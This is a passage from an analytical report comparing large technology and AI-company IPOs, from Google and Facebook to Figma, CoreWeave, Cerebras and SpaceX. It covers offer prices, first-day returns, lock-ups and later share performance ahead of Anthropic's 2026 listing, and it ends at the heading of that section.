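| Alibaba, Sept. 2014 | about $40 billion (2012) | $168 billion | 18 | $68 | $92.70 | $93.89 | $85 | $66 |
| Lyft, March 2019 | $15 billion (2018) | $24 billion | 11 | $72 | $87.24 | $78.29 | $41 | $28 |
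| Uber, May 2019 | $76 billion (2018) | $82 billion | 7 | $45 | $42 | $41.57 | $27 | $33 |
| Snowflake, Sept. 2020 | $12 billion (2020) | $33 billion | 83 | $120 | $245 | $253.93 | $235 | $320 |
| DoorDash, Dec. 2020 | $16 billion (2020) | $39 billion | 18 | $102 | $182 | $189.51 | $150 | $160 |
| Airbnb, Dec. 2020 | $18 billion (2020) | $47 billion | 13 | $68 | $146 | $144.71 | $150 | $180 |
| Rivian, Nov. 2021 | $28 billion (2021) | $67 billion | no sales yet | $78 | $106.75 | $100.73 | $23 | $33 |
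| Arm, Sept. 2023 | $64 billion (2023) | $55 billion | 20 | $51 | $56.10 | $63.59 | $130 | $140 |
| Figma, July 2025 | $12.5 billion (2024) | $19 billion | 24 | $33 | $85 | $115.50 | below $33 | – |

The multiple is the value at the offer price divided by roughly the latest twelve months of revenue. Values at the offer price are fully diluted, except those for Google, Alibaba, Snowflake and Rivian, which count only issued shares. The six- and twelve-month prices are approximate.

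Google listed five years after its last funding round. The other ten companies listed at a median of a little over twice their last private valuation. Only Arm, a chip designer, listed below its last private valuation, which its owner SoftBank had set by buying a stake in Arm from one of its own funds. Uber listed at 8% above its last private valuation as a whole company, but its share price was 8% below the $48.77 that investors had paid in its 2018 round.

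The median first-day return is 29% and the average is 61%. As in the large samples, most of the jump was already in the opening price, and the median change from open to close was almost zero. Figma alone adds 19 percentage points to the average. Its listing raised only $1.2 billion and is known mainly for its first-day gain, so including it in the table is a mild case of choosing a listing by its outcome.

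Six months after listing, eight of the eleven companies were below their first-day closing price, and the median return for all eleven was about −21%. After twelve months, six of the ten that listed before 2025 were below that price. The median return for the ten was about −18%, but the average was a gain of roughly 12% because Google and Arm had more than doubled. Phillips calculates that equal amounts invested in six of the largest took three years to catch up with an index fund.

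The multiple at the offer did not separate winners from losers over one year. Uber and Lyft had two of the three lowest multiples and lost money, while Snowflake gained about a quarter from its first close despite listing at 83 times sales. (By mid-2022 it had lost more than half of its first-close value.)

Market conditions probably mattered more, and because some companies shared them, the table contains fewer than eleven independent observations. Lyft and Uber both went through the pandemic crash of March 2020 in their first year after listing. Snowflake, DoorDash and Airbnb listed during the boom that followed, and Rivian listed days before technology shares peaked.

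### Google's auction

Google sold its shares in an auction to try to avoid the usual first-day jump in price. Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) described the aim as a "relatively stable price" in the days after the IPO. Google warned that buyers hoping for a quick profit might be disappointed, and it encouraged existing shareholders to sell so that supply would meet demand.

In this kind of auction, often called a Dutch auction, each investor bids for a number of shares at a chosen price. The seller starts with the highest bid and works down until the bids cover all the shares. Every successful bidder pays the price at that point, called the clearing price. If a company offers 20 million shares and receives bids for 8 million at $110, 7 million at $100 and 10 million at $95, the clearing price is $95. Everyone who bid more receives all the shares they wanted, so little unmet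 demand should remain to push up the price when trading starts.

Google had issued shares to its staff without registering them, and in August 2004 it had to offer to buy back nearly 29 million of them. For its stock market listing, it had planned to sell 24.6 million shares at $108 to $135, according to its filing for the buyback. It then cut the range to $85 to $95, and its shareholders reduced the number they would sell (Shread, 2004, *Google Cleared for Takeoff*). Google (2004) announced a sale of 19.6 million shares at $85, which raised $1.67 billion. The sale would have raised about $3 billion with the planned number of shares at the middle of the original price range.

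According to Crossing Wall Street's *Google Turns 10* (2014), Google's shares opened at $100 and closed at $100.34 on their first day. The close was 18% above the offer price, a gain near the long-run average for ordinary IPOs. Oh (2007) argues in *The Dutch Auction Myth* that Google deliberately lowered the offer price to create enthusiasm. The company gave up about $300 million in proceeds, and many bidders received surprisingly few shares.

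Google's listing does not test whether an auction removes the first-day jump in price, because Google does not seem to have charged the clearing price. Evidence from other auctions is discouraging. Oh reports that the US auction platform OpenIPO missed its founder's target of keeping first-day returns below 10%, and that 18 of 23 foreign countries that had allowed IPO auctions had effectively given them up. *Why Do IPO Auctions Fail?* (Jagannathan and Sherman, 2006) blames large, unexpected swings in the number of bidders, the winner's curse, and bidders' temptation to do less research and rely on other people's bids. *Souffle a la Google?* (Internet News, 2004) reported that Google's filing warned bidders of the winner's curse.

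Google was worth more than $27 billion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Washington Times (2004), which was near the forecast of a small prediction market in Iowa. That value proved far too low, as the shares almost doubled in the next six months. A columnist for Fortune (2014), who had called buyers "suckers" and thought the shares were worth less than half their price, admitted ten years later that they had gained 1,084%.

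Google's revenue shows how a high multiple can mislead. Its April filing reported net revenue of $962 million for 2003, so the $23 billion offer value was 24 times sales. But socalTECH's *Google Lowers Offering Range* (2004) gives revenue of $700 million for the second quarter of 2004, or $2.8 billion at an annual rate, which lowers the multiple to about 8. The multiples differ partly because the April figure left out money that Google passed on to partner websites, and partly because quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year.

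### Facebook

A few days before its IPO, Facebook raised its price range from $28–$35 to $34–$38. It then enlarged the offering by a quarter, to 421 million shares, with existing shareholders selling all the extra shares. The offer price of $38 was 21% above the midpoint of the original range and valued the company at $104 billion, a figure that London Loves Tech (2022) also gives.

Shares priced this far above their first range usually jump when trading begins. Facebook's did not, probably because the company and its early investors had already used up the demand by raising the price and selling more shares. Large investors also had reason for doubt. Facebook's users were moving to phones, where it showed almost no advertising, and during the road show analysts at its underwriters cut their revenue forecasts and told large clients but not the public.

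Trading in Facebook began with a software failure at Nasdaq. The exchange's system calculated an opening price, then checked whether any orders had changed in the meantime and started again if they had. Orders changed so often that the system could not finish. Nasdaq's managers removed a few lines of code without understanding the cause, according to the SEC (2013), and the auction ran at 11:30 a.m. using orders received up to 11:11. It missed more than 38,000 orders, of which about 30,000 stayed stuck for over two hours.

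Brokers received no confirmations and could not tell how many Facebook shares they owned, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains. When Nasdaq released more than 13,000 of the stuck orders at 1:50 p.m., the price fell 93 cents in one second, according to the brokerage Themis Trading. Finextra's *Nasdaq OMX hit with record $10m fine over Facebook IPO fiasco* (2013) reports that market participants lost an estimated $500 million. Nasdaq set aside $62 million to compensate affected firms and later paid $26.5 million to settle a class action, according to Munis's *Here's how SpaceX's debut stacks up against other major IPOs* (2026).

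Facebook's shares opened at $42.05, fell to the $38 offer price and closed at $38.23. The underwriters had over-allotted about 63 million shares and could buy back that many, and they were buying at $38 to stop a further fall. On the second day the shares closed 10% below the offer price, as Phillips (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*. That close was a better measure of demand than the first day's, which the underwriters' buying had supported.

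After three months Facebook's shares were 47% below the offer price, according to KEYT, and in early September they hit a low of $17.73. The software failure cannot explain a decline that long. The expiry of lock-ups may have contributed, but the evidence is mixed. The shares fell 6% in August when the first 271 million locked shares became free to trade, but rose 13% in November when about 800 million more did. By then investors had known the date for months, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had promised not to sell for a year.

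In the year after Facebook's IPO, its trailing revenue grew by more than a third while its share price dropped by 31%, so investors were paying about half as much for each dollar of sales. The shares closed at only $23.32 on May 29, 2013, according to *Nasdaq paying $10M to settle Facebook disruption*. They recovered that summer, when quarterly results showed that advertising on phones was growing quickly. The shares passed their first-day closing price in August 2013, and five years after the IPO they were 289% above the offer price.

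Doubts about Facebook in 2012 were reasonable, because nobody yet knew whether it could earn money on phones. For a forecaster, the date being forecast mattered more than any judgment about the company's long-term worth. Someone who correctly expected Facebook to become one of the world's most valuable companies would still have badly overestimated its price six or twelve months after the listing.

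### Lyft and Uber

Lyft and Uber, the two largest American ride-hailing companies, listed six weeks apart in 2019. Lyft went first, so Uber's investors could see its public price. *A year of listing dangerously* (Sraders, 2019) reports that expectations for both were high at the start of the year. In 2018 bankers had told Uber that it might be worth as much as $120 billion.

Lyft listed first, on Friday, March 29, 2019. It had originally planned to charge $62 to $68 a share but charged $72, and the shares opened at $87.24, according to Statista. They closed that day at $78.29 and fell on Monday to $69.01, below the offer price.

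Uber then priced its shares cautiously at $45, near the bottom of its $44 to $50 range, hoping to avoid a similar fall, Firstpost reported. But the shares opened at $42 and closed at $41.57, down 7.6%, although the US market recovered from early losses and ended the day higher. Only about a fifth of IPOs in the previous two years had fallen on their first day. Lyft fell another 6.9% that day, which left it 28% below its offer price.

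Lyft's fall had already lowered Uber's price before trading began. When Uber set its offer price, each company was worth about 7 times its trailing sales. But Lyft's revenue had nearly doubled over the previous year, while Uber's had grown only about 20% in its latest quarter. Paying the same multiple for Uber made sense only if investors expected it to be more profitable than Lyft or to outlast it. The further decline in Uber's price suggests that many investors expected neither.

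After Lyft listed, its daily share price was a better guide to Uber's value than Uber's own last funding round. But a forecaster who applied Lyft's multiple to Uber just before Uber listed would have predicted roughly the offer price and missed the drop that followed. The two listings should not count as separate evidence about technology IPOs, because the same change of opinion about ride-hailing lowered both share prices.

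### WeWork and the listings that did not happen

WeWork, which leased offices and rented them out by the desk, expected to go public in 2019, as Lyft and Uber did. SoftBank had invested in January at a valuation of $47 billion, about 26 times WeWork's 2018 revenue. In August the company published its prospectus, which disclosed a 2018 loss of $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion. The prospectus also described business dealings between WeWork and its chief executive, Adam Neumann, who controlled the company through shares with extra votes.

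In September WeWork considered listing at $10 billion to $12 billion, but investors were so hostile that it gave up its plans (Fortune, 2019), withdrawing the offering a few days after Neumann resigned. It had been counting on the IPO for cash, since a $6 billion loan depended on raising at least $3 billion from the sale. In October SoftBank rescued the company in a deal that valued it at about $8 billion, 83% below its January valuation.

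WeWork is not in the table because it had no offer price or first close in 2019. Using the $8 billion valuation as its offer value and adding it to the ten companies whose last private valuation was reasonably recent would lower the median value at the offer from about 2.2 times the last private valuation to 2.1. The worst result would change from Arm's 15% fall to WeWork's 83% fall.

Omitting one company is unlikely to change the typical result much, but it can hide how bad the worst results are. A forecaster who used only completed listings would have given almost no chance to a loss as large as the one WeWork's investors suffered.

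### Figma

Figma makes software for designing websites and apps. In 2022 Adobe agreed to buy it for $20 billion, but dropped the deal the next year after regulators objected. When Figma went public in July 2025, the offer price of $33 a share valued it at $19.3 billion, slightly less than Adobe had agreed to pay.

Figma's IPO put only 36.9 million shares on the market, about 8% of the company. Investors had ordered many times that number, and Figma set the offer price above a range it had already raised once. The shares opened at $85 and closed at $115.50, 250% above the offer price. At the close, Figma was worth about $68 billion on a fully diluted basis, more than 80 times its trailing sales. Investors who bought at the offer price gained about $3 billion in a day.

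Figma's shares rose again on their second day of trading and fell 27% on the third. In early September the company published its first quarterly results since listing. Revenue was up 41% from a year earlier, but the shares dropped about 20% to around $55. By late November they traded in the mid-$30s, having lost nearly all of their first-day gain within four months. By the end of January they were below the offer price.

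Adobe's bid, the offer price and the November price all valued Figma at roughly $20 billion, while the first close valued it at more than three times that. Figma's sales were growing about 40% a year, which gives no reason to think the business lost two thirds of its value between the first close and November. The first close appears to have been too high, most likely because a small float was in very high demand, as Edward Miller's theory would predict.

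A small float does not by itself make a share price collapse. Google's shares kept rising after it sold only about 7% of them, whereas Facebook's fell by half after it sold about 20%. A very large first-day jump does not always reverse within a year either. Snowflake and Airbnb both doubled on their first day and were above that day's close twelve months later. Investors should have doubted Figma's first closing price because it combined a small float, a price far above a recent takeover bid, and a multiple that even fast growth could hardly justify.

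### The claim that every comparable listing lost a third

A week after Anthropic's debut, its shares had fallen 14.8%, from a first close of $97.17 to $82.79. On November 26, Scott (2026) claimed in *History Warns Anthropic* that "every comparable mega-IPO" had lost at least a third within two years. The article lists nine companies: Facebook, Uber, Snap, Lyft, Airbnb, Snowflake, DoorDash, Tesla and Coinbase. At their lowest points, the median company was 64.3% below its first close, and the best, Tesla, was 33.9% below. The median fall would take Anthropic's shares to $34.69, which Scott calls a "potential floor".

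Similar numbers had circulated in June, around the time of SpaceX's listing. Slavina's *Joe Consorti* relays a claim by the market commentator Joe Consorti that Facebook was down 54% and Lyft 79% one year after going public. Both numbers match the worst points in Scott's article, 53.6% and 79.5%, rather than the one-year returns. After a year, Facebook was down about 31% and Lyft about 64%. Facebook had hit its low less than four months after listing. Scott correctly describes the figures as worst points but names no source, so it is unclear whether the two lists have a common origin.

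The main weakness in Scott's analysis is the method of choosing cases. All nine companies had closed at least 10% below their first close within six trading days. Anthropic had done the same, so comparing it with companies that had a similar start is reasonable. But Scott measures each company's loss from its first close, so the result includes the early fall that qualified the company for the list. Google could not have qualified, because in two years it never closed more than 1% below its first close.

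The list also omits Arm, which qualified, and with Arm included the claim does not hold for "every" company. Arm closed its fourth day of trading 13% below its first close. Its lowest price in the next two years was $46.50, 27% below the first close, and the shares had more than doubled within twelve months. Arm is British, but it listed on Nasdaq, and its listing was far larger than Tesla's, which raised only $226 million in 2010 and hardly counts as a "mega-IPO".

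Even so, large temporary losses are common among companies that were not chosen for having had them. In the table above, nine of the eleven companies (all but Google and Arm) traded at least a third below their first close at some point within two years.

A worst point is very different from a return. An investor would lose 64.3% only by buying at the first close and selling on the worst day of the next two years, which nobody can identify in advance. The measure can never be positive, and a longer period can only leave it unchanged or make it worse.

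A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share's price moves at random, with volatility σ of 60% a year, which is plausible for a newly listed technology company, and is as likely to end two years higher as lower. The chance that it is at least a third below its starting price at some point within T years is

P = 2 × Φ(−b / (σ√T))

Here b is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405, because the price has to rise by half to undo a fall of a third. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For two years, the formula gives 63%.

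The factor of 2 arises because a share that has fallen by a third is then as likely to finish above that level as below it. The chance of finishing down by at least a third is therefore about 32%, half the chance of falling that far at some point along the way.

Choosing shares that have already dropped by 10% makes the measure look even worse. They need to fall only another 26% to be a third below their first close, and the chance of that within two years is 72%. Scott's nine out of nine is a higher rate than that, but the companies' losses were not independent. Lyft and Uber fell together in March 2020, and Airbnb, Snowflake, DoorDash and Coinbase did in 2022.

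Real data show the same gap between worst points and returns. Keith Lerner of the bank Truist examined 30 major software and technology IPOs, as the Miami Herald reports. The median company suffered a fall of 54% at some point in its first year, yet its return after twelve months was a loss of only 9%, and 43% of the shares had risen. (Analysts usually measure such falls from the latest peak, which makes them larger than falls from the first close.)

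Lists based on size give a fairer picture. A Reuters analysis in Fortune's *Ghosts of Past Tech IPOs Could Haunt Snap's Performance* (2017) covered the 25 largest technology IPOs worldwide, regardless of how they had performed. Sixteen fell in the twelve months after their first close, and eight of the ten largest lost between 25% and 71%. These results support caution about buying at the first close, but they don't imply that a loss of a third is inevitable.

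Scott's own figures are also less alarming when they measure returns. After one year, three of the nine companies were above their first close, and the median was 23.9% below it. The median loss was smaller for someone who bought after the early fall, as an investor reading the article would. Each share had already dropped by at least 10% when it qualified for the list, so the median loss from that point was at most about 15%.

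## AI listings before Anthropic: CoreWeave, Zhipu, MiniMax, Cerebras and SpaceX

Five companies whose value depends heavily on AI went public between March 2025 and June 2026, before Anthropic. CoreWeave rents out computing power, and Cerebras designs chips. SpaceX launches rockets, runs a satellite internet service and owns an AI developer. Of the five, only the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax earn their money mainly from their own AI models.

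| | CoreWeave | Zhipu | MiniMax | Cerebras | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trading day | Mar. 28, 2025 | Jan. 8, 2026 | Jan. 9, 2026 | May 14, 2026 | June 12, 2026 |
| Last private valuation | $23 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $4.2 billion | about $23 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| First price range | $47–55 | fixed | HK$151–165 | $115–125 | fixed |
| Offer price | $40 | HK$116.20 | HK$165 | $185 | $135 |
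| Opening price | $39 | HK$120 | HK$235.40 | $350 | $150 |
| First close | $40 | HK$131.50 | HK$345 | $311.07 | $160.95 |
| First-day return | 0% | 13% | 109% | 68% | 19% |
| Part of the company sold | 8% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| Value at offer | $23 billion | $6.6 billion | $6.5 billion | $56 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| Price-to-sales multiple | 12 | about 100 | about 100 | 111 | 91 |

The multiple uses roughly the latest twelve months of revenue. Values at the offer are fully diluted for CoreWeave and Cerebras and are based only on issued shares for the others. The parts sold by Cerebras and SpaceX include the greenshoe.

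### CoreWeave

CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them to technology companies. Its revenue grew from $0.2 billion in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, but Microsoft accounted for 62% of the 2024 figure. Investors worried about the debt and the dependence on one customer. CoreWeave had planned to raise about $2.5 billion by selling 49 million shares at $47 to $55, but it sold 37.5 million at $40 and raised $1.5 billion. Nvidia, already a shareholder and CoreWeave's main supplier, reportedly ordered $250 million of the shares.

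CoreWeave's shares opened at $39 and closed at exactly $40, possibly with the underwriters' support. The next trading day's close of about $37 was therefore probably a better measure of demand. The shares then gained more than 40% in one day. By late June 2025 they had passed $180, helped by large contracts with OpenAI and by first-quarter revenue five times that of a year earlier.

In mid-August, CoreWeave's share price fell by about a third in two days, after the company reported its second-quarter results and just before its lock-up ended. Six months after listing, the shares were still worth about three times their first close. They ended 2025 at a little over $70.

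Weak demand for the shares before the listing was followed by a weak first day of trading, as it usually is in Ritter's data. But investors who judged the company's value by the cut in the offer price were badly wrong for at least the rest of the year.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax were the first developers of large general AI models to trade publicly. They listed in Hong Kong one day apart, and each raised about $0.6 billion at a valuation of about $6.5 billion. Each had revenue of roughly $65 million over its latest reported twelve months. Zhipu sells mostly to Chinese companies and public bodies, while MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, largely from consumer apps.

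Hong Kong offerings often include cornerstone investors, who get a guaranteed number of shares and in return usually agree to hold them for six months. These investors took roughly two thirds of Zhipu's offering and more than half of MiniMax's. That left 3% or 4% of each company free to trade, worth about $200 million at the offer price.

MiniMax's shares more than doubled on the first day, but Zhipu's rose only 13%. The two companies had almost the same size, multiple and float, and they listed in the same market in the same week, so none of these can explain the difference. Investors may have preferred MiniMax's consumer business, but if so, the preference did not last. By February 20, after both had released new models, Zhipu traded above HK$700 and MiniMax above HK$900, each about six times its offer price.

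These two companies are the closest precedents for Anthropic and OpenAI in line of business, but they differ the most in scale. Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May 2026 was about 700 times either company's revenue. The rise in their share prices shows that some public investors were willing to pay very high multiples for AI models. It is weak evidence of how much stock investors would buy at those multiples, because only about $200 million of each company's shares were free to trade.

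### Cerebras

Cerebras makes processors from whole silicon wafers, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* reports that the company raised its price range from $115–$125 a share to $150–$160, then settled on $185, 54% above the middle of the first range. Investors ordered more than 20 times as many shares as were on offer, according to Quartz (2026).

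The shares opened at $350, 89% above the offer price, and closed at $311.07. They fell another 10% the next day, to $279.72. By then, someone who bought at the open had lost 20%, while a client who received shares in the offering was still up 51%.

Cerebras raised $5.55 billion from the 30 million shares in its main offering. Particle.news' *Cerebras Shares Fall Back After Whirlwind IPO Debut* gives a total of $6.38 billion, which includes the 4.5 million greenshoe shares.

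Published market values differ much more. At the opening price Cerebras was worth $106.75 billion fully diluted, according to The Machine Herald (2026), but only $75 billion based on its 215 million issued shares. The fully diluted figure includes about 90 million more shares that staff and holders of warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) could still receive. Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, so its value at the first close was 131 times sales on issued shares and 186 times fully diluted.

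Cerebras's last funding round, in February, valued it at about $23 billion, Parameter reported. Its value at the offer three months later was more than 140% higher, so the February valuation was already badly out of date. Granda and colleagues put the rise at only about 30% because they measured it from the final private mark, which had risen since February.

### SpaceX's fixed price

SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, in a share exchange that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. This was SpaceX's last private valuation, but an unusual one, because Musk controlled both companies and no outside investor negotiated the price. Adjusted for a later stock split, the exchange valued each SpaceX share at about $105. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company also paid an average of $105.32 to buy back ordinary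 Class A shares that spring. The offer price of $135 a share was 28% higher.

SpaceX set a single price of $135 a share instead of a price range. It named the price in its June 3 filing, the day before the road show began, and did not change it. *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut* (Gioino, 2026) put investors' orders at more than $250 billion, or 3.3 times the main offering. Because the price was fixed, that demand could affect only how many shares each investor received, and forecasters could not judge demand by how far the offer price moved from an initial range.

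SpaceX reserved about 30% of the shares in its IPO for individual investors, roughly three times the usual portion. They may have received less, since Yellow's *SpaceX's $75B IPO Lock-Ups Complicate Insider Exit Narrative* reports that the final allocation cut back retail orders and favored institutions.

SpaceX shares began trading at $150 at about 11:46 a.m. on June 12, more than two hours after the market opened, because Nasdaq needed that long to match the orders. About 76 million shares, worth $11.4 billion, changed hands at the open. That was 12% of the shares sold in the IPO, compared with an average of 8% for opening auctions. The price reached $176.52 during the day before closing at $160.95, the figure in Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Gioino gives $161.11, probably from a trade outside the closing auction. Both prices give a first-day return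 of 19%.

### Proceeds and market value at SpaceX

News reports give three correct figures for what SpaceX raised, which differ in whether they include the greenshoe, the underwriters' option to buy extra shares, and whether they deduct fees. The main offering of 555.6 million shares raised $75 billion. The underwriters then exercised the full greenshoe, which brought the total to 638.9 million shares and $86.25 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of $85.7 billion, but the registration statement gives the same number as net proceeds, after fees and expenses. orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026) puts the underwriters' fee at $500 million, which accounts for most of the difference between $86.25 billion and $85.7 billion. Any comparison with the $81.3 billion that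 Anthropic raised has to include the greenshoe for both companies or exclude it for both.

The company's value at the offer price depends even more on what one counts:

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued shares, without Musk's restricted ones | 11.8 billion | $1.59 trillion |
| All issued shares | 13.1 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| Also staff options and stock awards | 13.7 billion | $1.85 trillion |
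| Also shares promised for two purchases | 14.4 billion | $1.95 trillion |

The usual figure of $1.77 trillion for SpaceX's value includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but does not yet fully own. Most of them become his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend on a vast amount of computing power in space. At $135 a share, these restricted shares account for $176 billion of the total.

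The $1.25 trillion valuation from February appears to exclude them and to include staff options and awards. The $1.77 trillion figure is 42% higher, but the price per share rose by only 28%.

The two purchases in the last row are the coding company Cursor and radio spectrum from EchoStar. The $60 billion for Cursor is payable in shares, under an option that SpaceX exercised within days of listing, according to Fortune (2026). The number of shares depends on the price shortly before the deal closes. SpaceX would issue 444 million shares at $135 each but 556 million at $108, so a lower share price would dilute the other shareholders more.

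Estimates of the multiple range from 90 to 96 times sales for similar reasons. Axios' *SpaceX shoots 19% higher in first day of trading* gives 90, close to the result of using issued shares and revenue for the twelve months to March 2026. Using revenue for calendar 2025 instead gives 94, which is Gioino's figure.

### From $225 to $108

| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
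| June 12, first close | $160.95 | +19% |
| June 16, highest price | $225.64 | +67% |
| July 15, first trades below the offer price | $132.28 (low) | −2% |
| July 16, first close below it | $131.11 | −3% |
| July 31, close | $108.37 | −20% |
| August 6, first release of locked shares | $114.92 | −15% |
| Late October | $145.23 | +8% |
| November 27 | $127.44 | −6% |

SpaceX's shares kept rising for two trading days after their debut. The Next Web's *SpaceX shares slide again as the post-IPO rally keeps unwinding* puts the June 16 peak at $225.64. At that price, the company was worth almost $3 trillion and had briefly overtaken Microsoft and Amazon. The shares closed that day at about $201, and two days later they fell to $178.50 at one point, according to Reuters' *SpaceX shares fall as post-IPO frenzy loses steam* (2026).

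The decline continued for six weeks. Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026) reports that the shares first traded below $135 on July 15. Some of the fall came from news about rockets. Redmond's *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch* describes a drop of more than 5% on July 17, after the company called off a Starship launch. The shares closed July at $108.37. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) calculates that the company lost a record $772.8 billion in market value between June and July, and describes the listing as a growing cautionary tale for Anthropic and OpenAI.

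Professional estimates of SpaceX's value were of little help. Tully (2026) reports in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* that analysts at more than a dozen banks published price targets in early July, nearly all bullish, and that the shares fell below the offer price within days. Morningstar's estimate has so far been too low. Its analysts valued the company at $780 billion before the listing, and at the end of July its market value was still more than 80% above that.

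SpaceX's first results as a listed company, published on August 4, showed a very large increase in spending on research and infrastructure, much of it for AI (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell*, 2026). The shares fell nearly 14% the next day.

### The staged lock-up

SpaceX had sold less than 5% of its shares, compared with about 20% in an average IPO. The rest would have been far too many to release on one day, so the company and its underwriters agreed on a long series of dates. The registration statement gives the maximum number of shares that holders could sell from each:

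| Release | Newly tradable shares | Total tradable | Part of issued shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, with greenshoe | 0.64 billion | 0.64 billion | 5% |
| August 6, after first results | 0.91 billion | 1.55 billion | 12% |
| August 20 to late October, six dates | 1.68 billion | 3.23 billion | 25% |
| November, after third-quarter results | 1.3 billion | 4.5 billion | 35% |
| December 8 | 0.80 billion | 5.3 billion | 41% |

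Another 1.8 billion shares follow in stages during 2027. Musk's own holding, up to 6.4 billion shares, stays locked until June 2027.

One clause tied the supply of shares to their price, so that more could be sold when demand was strong than when it was weak. Investors could have sold another 456 million shares in August if the price had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days before the results. The price did not meet that condition, so those shares stayed locked until December.

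August 6 was an unusually clear test of the lock-up theory, because the number of tradable SpaceX shares more than doubled in a day. The price rose 6.1% to $114.92, according to KIRO 7. Vested Finance's *SpaceX passes its first lockup expiry test with a $500 billion rally* reports that after five trading sessions the price was 35% above its close the day before the release and back above the offer price.

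This doesn't refute the theory that a small float had inflated the price. Investors had known about the release since June, and many had probably sold or sold short in advance. Nicolas Owens, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock*, thought it conceivable that much of the July decline came from this anticipation. Short sellers who had bet on heavy insider selling would then have had to buy shares when it didn't happen. On this reading, the expected extra supply lowered the price before August 6, and the rise afterwards was a correction. But the theory is hard to prove wrong with one company, because it can explain both a fall before the release and a rise after it.

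The later releases fit less well with Owens's expectation that the new supply would outweigh demand. The number of tradable shares doubled again from mid-August to late October, but the price was about $145 at both ends of that period. On November 27, with seven times as many tradable shares as in June, the price was above its late-July level. Better results probably made up for the extra supply. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier, and a profit of $4.4 billion.

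As a result, SpaceX's revenue multiple fell much further than its share price. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives a latest price of $127.44. At that price, SpaceX was worth about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 91 times trailing revenue at the offer. Someone who bought at the first close had lost 21%, which happens to equal the median six-month loss among the eleven earlier technology listings.

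### Entry into the indexes

CRSP, FTSE Russell, MSCI and Nasdaq all added SpaceX to indexes within 25 days of its listing. JPMorgan estimated that entry into Nasdaq's index alone moved $4 billion of shares to index funds (Fortune, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria called the early entry "a little bit of a bailout" because it gave the company guaranteed buyers before insiders could sell.

Despite this buying, SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price about a week after the last of these additions, which fits the view that traders had bought ahead of the funds and then sold to them. By July 22, one of the funds, the Invesco QQQ Trust, alone held 39.7 million shares, or 6% of those sold in the IPO.

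TD Securities estimated that the larger float could raise SpaceX's weight in the Nasdaq-100 from about 1% to more than 3.5% in September (CNN, 2026). At a constant share price, the Invesco fund would then have needed about 100 million more shares, while holders became free to sell more than 900 million on August 6 alone. Index funds can absorb only a small part of the shares released from such a lock-up, so other investors must be willing to buy the rest.

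### Which features went with large jumps and later falls

Changes to the offer price best separated the high first-day returns from the low ones. CoreWeave cut its price to 22% below the middle of its range, and its shares did not rise. MiniMax sold shares at the top of its range and Cerebras sold them far above its range, and both stocks jumped. Zhipu and SpaceX fixed their prices in advance and had moderate gains. This pattern agrees with the partial adjustment in Ritter's larger samples, although MiniMax's return was far larger than its small price change would suggest.

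Among these companies, a small float did not go with a large first-day rise. SpaceX sold the smallest share of its stock and rose 19%, while Cerebras sold the largest and rose 68%. A small float may affect how widely a price swings more than whether it rises or falls on the first day. Ritter made this point about SpaceX in The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*. SpaceX's stock rose 67% and fell by more than half within seven weeks, which is consistent with his view.

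Four of the five companies listed at similar multiples, 91 to 111 times sales, but their first-day returns ranged from 13% to 109%. Zhipu and MiniMax multiplied in value within six weeks, while SpaceX was below its offer price within five and Cerebras lost 10% on its second day. CoreWeave, which had the lowest multiple and the weakest reception, tripled in value in six months. Very high multiples were not always followed by an early fall, but the long-run data on such companies cover three years, and none of the four had been listed for a full year by December 2026.

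The effect of size is hard to separate from other factors, because SpaceX was more than 30 times as large as the next biggest company in the group. Its listing shows that the US market could absorb $86 billion of new shares from one company and, over the following months, several times as many from insiders, at a price still well above the last private one. This is probably the most useful fact from the five listings for Anthropic and OpenAI, since no earlier offering had tested the market on that scale.

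SpaceX's share price is much weaker evidence about the value of AI models, because a buyer could have been optimistic about satellites and doubtful about AI, or the reverse. In the February merger, xAI accounted for $250 billion of the $1.25 trillion combined value, or a fifth. In 2025, AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending, and the AI business lost $6.4 billion before interest and tax, while the satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion.

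Some of SpaceX's AI revenue also comes from Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power for $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about 25% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. CoreWeave and Cerebras both have large contracts with OpenAI. Investors who bought these three companies were therefore betting partly that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep paying. If either developer cut its spending sharply, its suppliers' shares would probably fall along with its own value. A forecaster should not treat a high price for the suppliers as independent confirmation of the developers' valuations.

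## Anthropic's listing in November 2026

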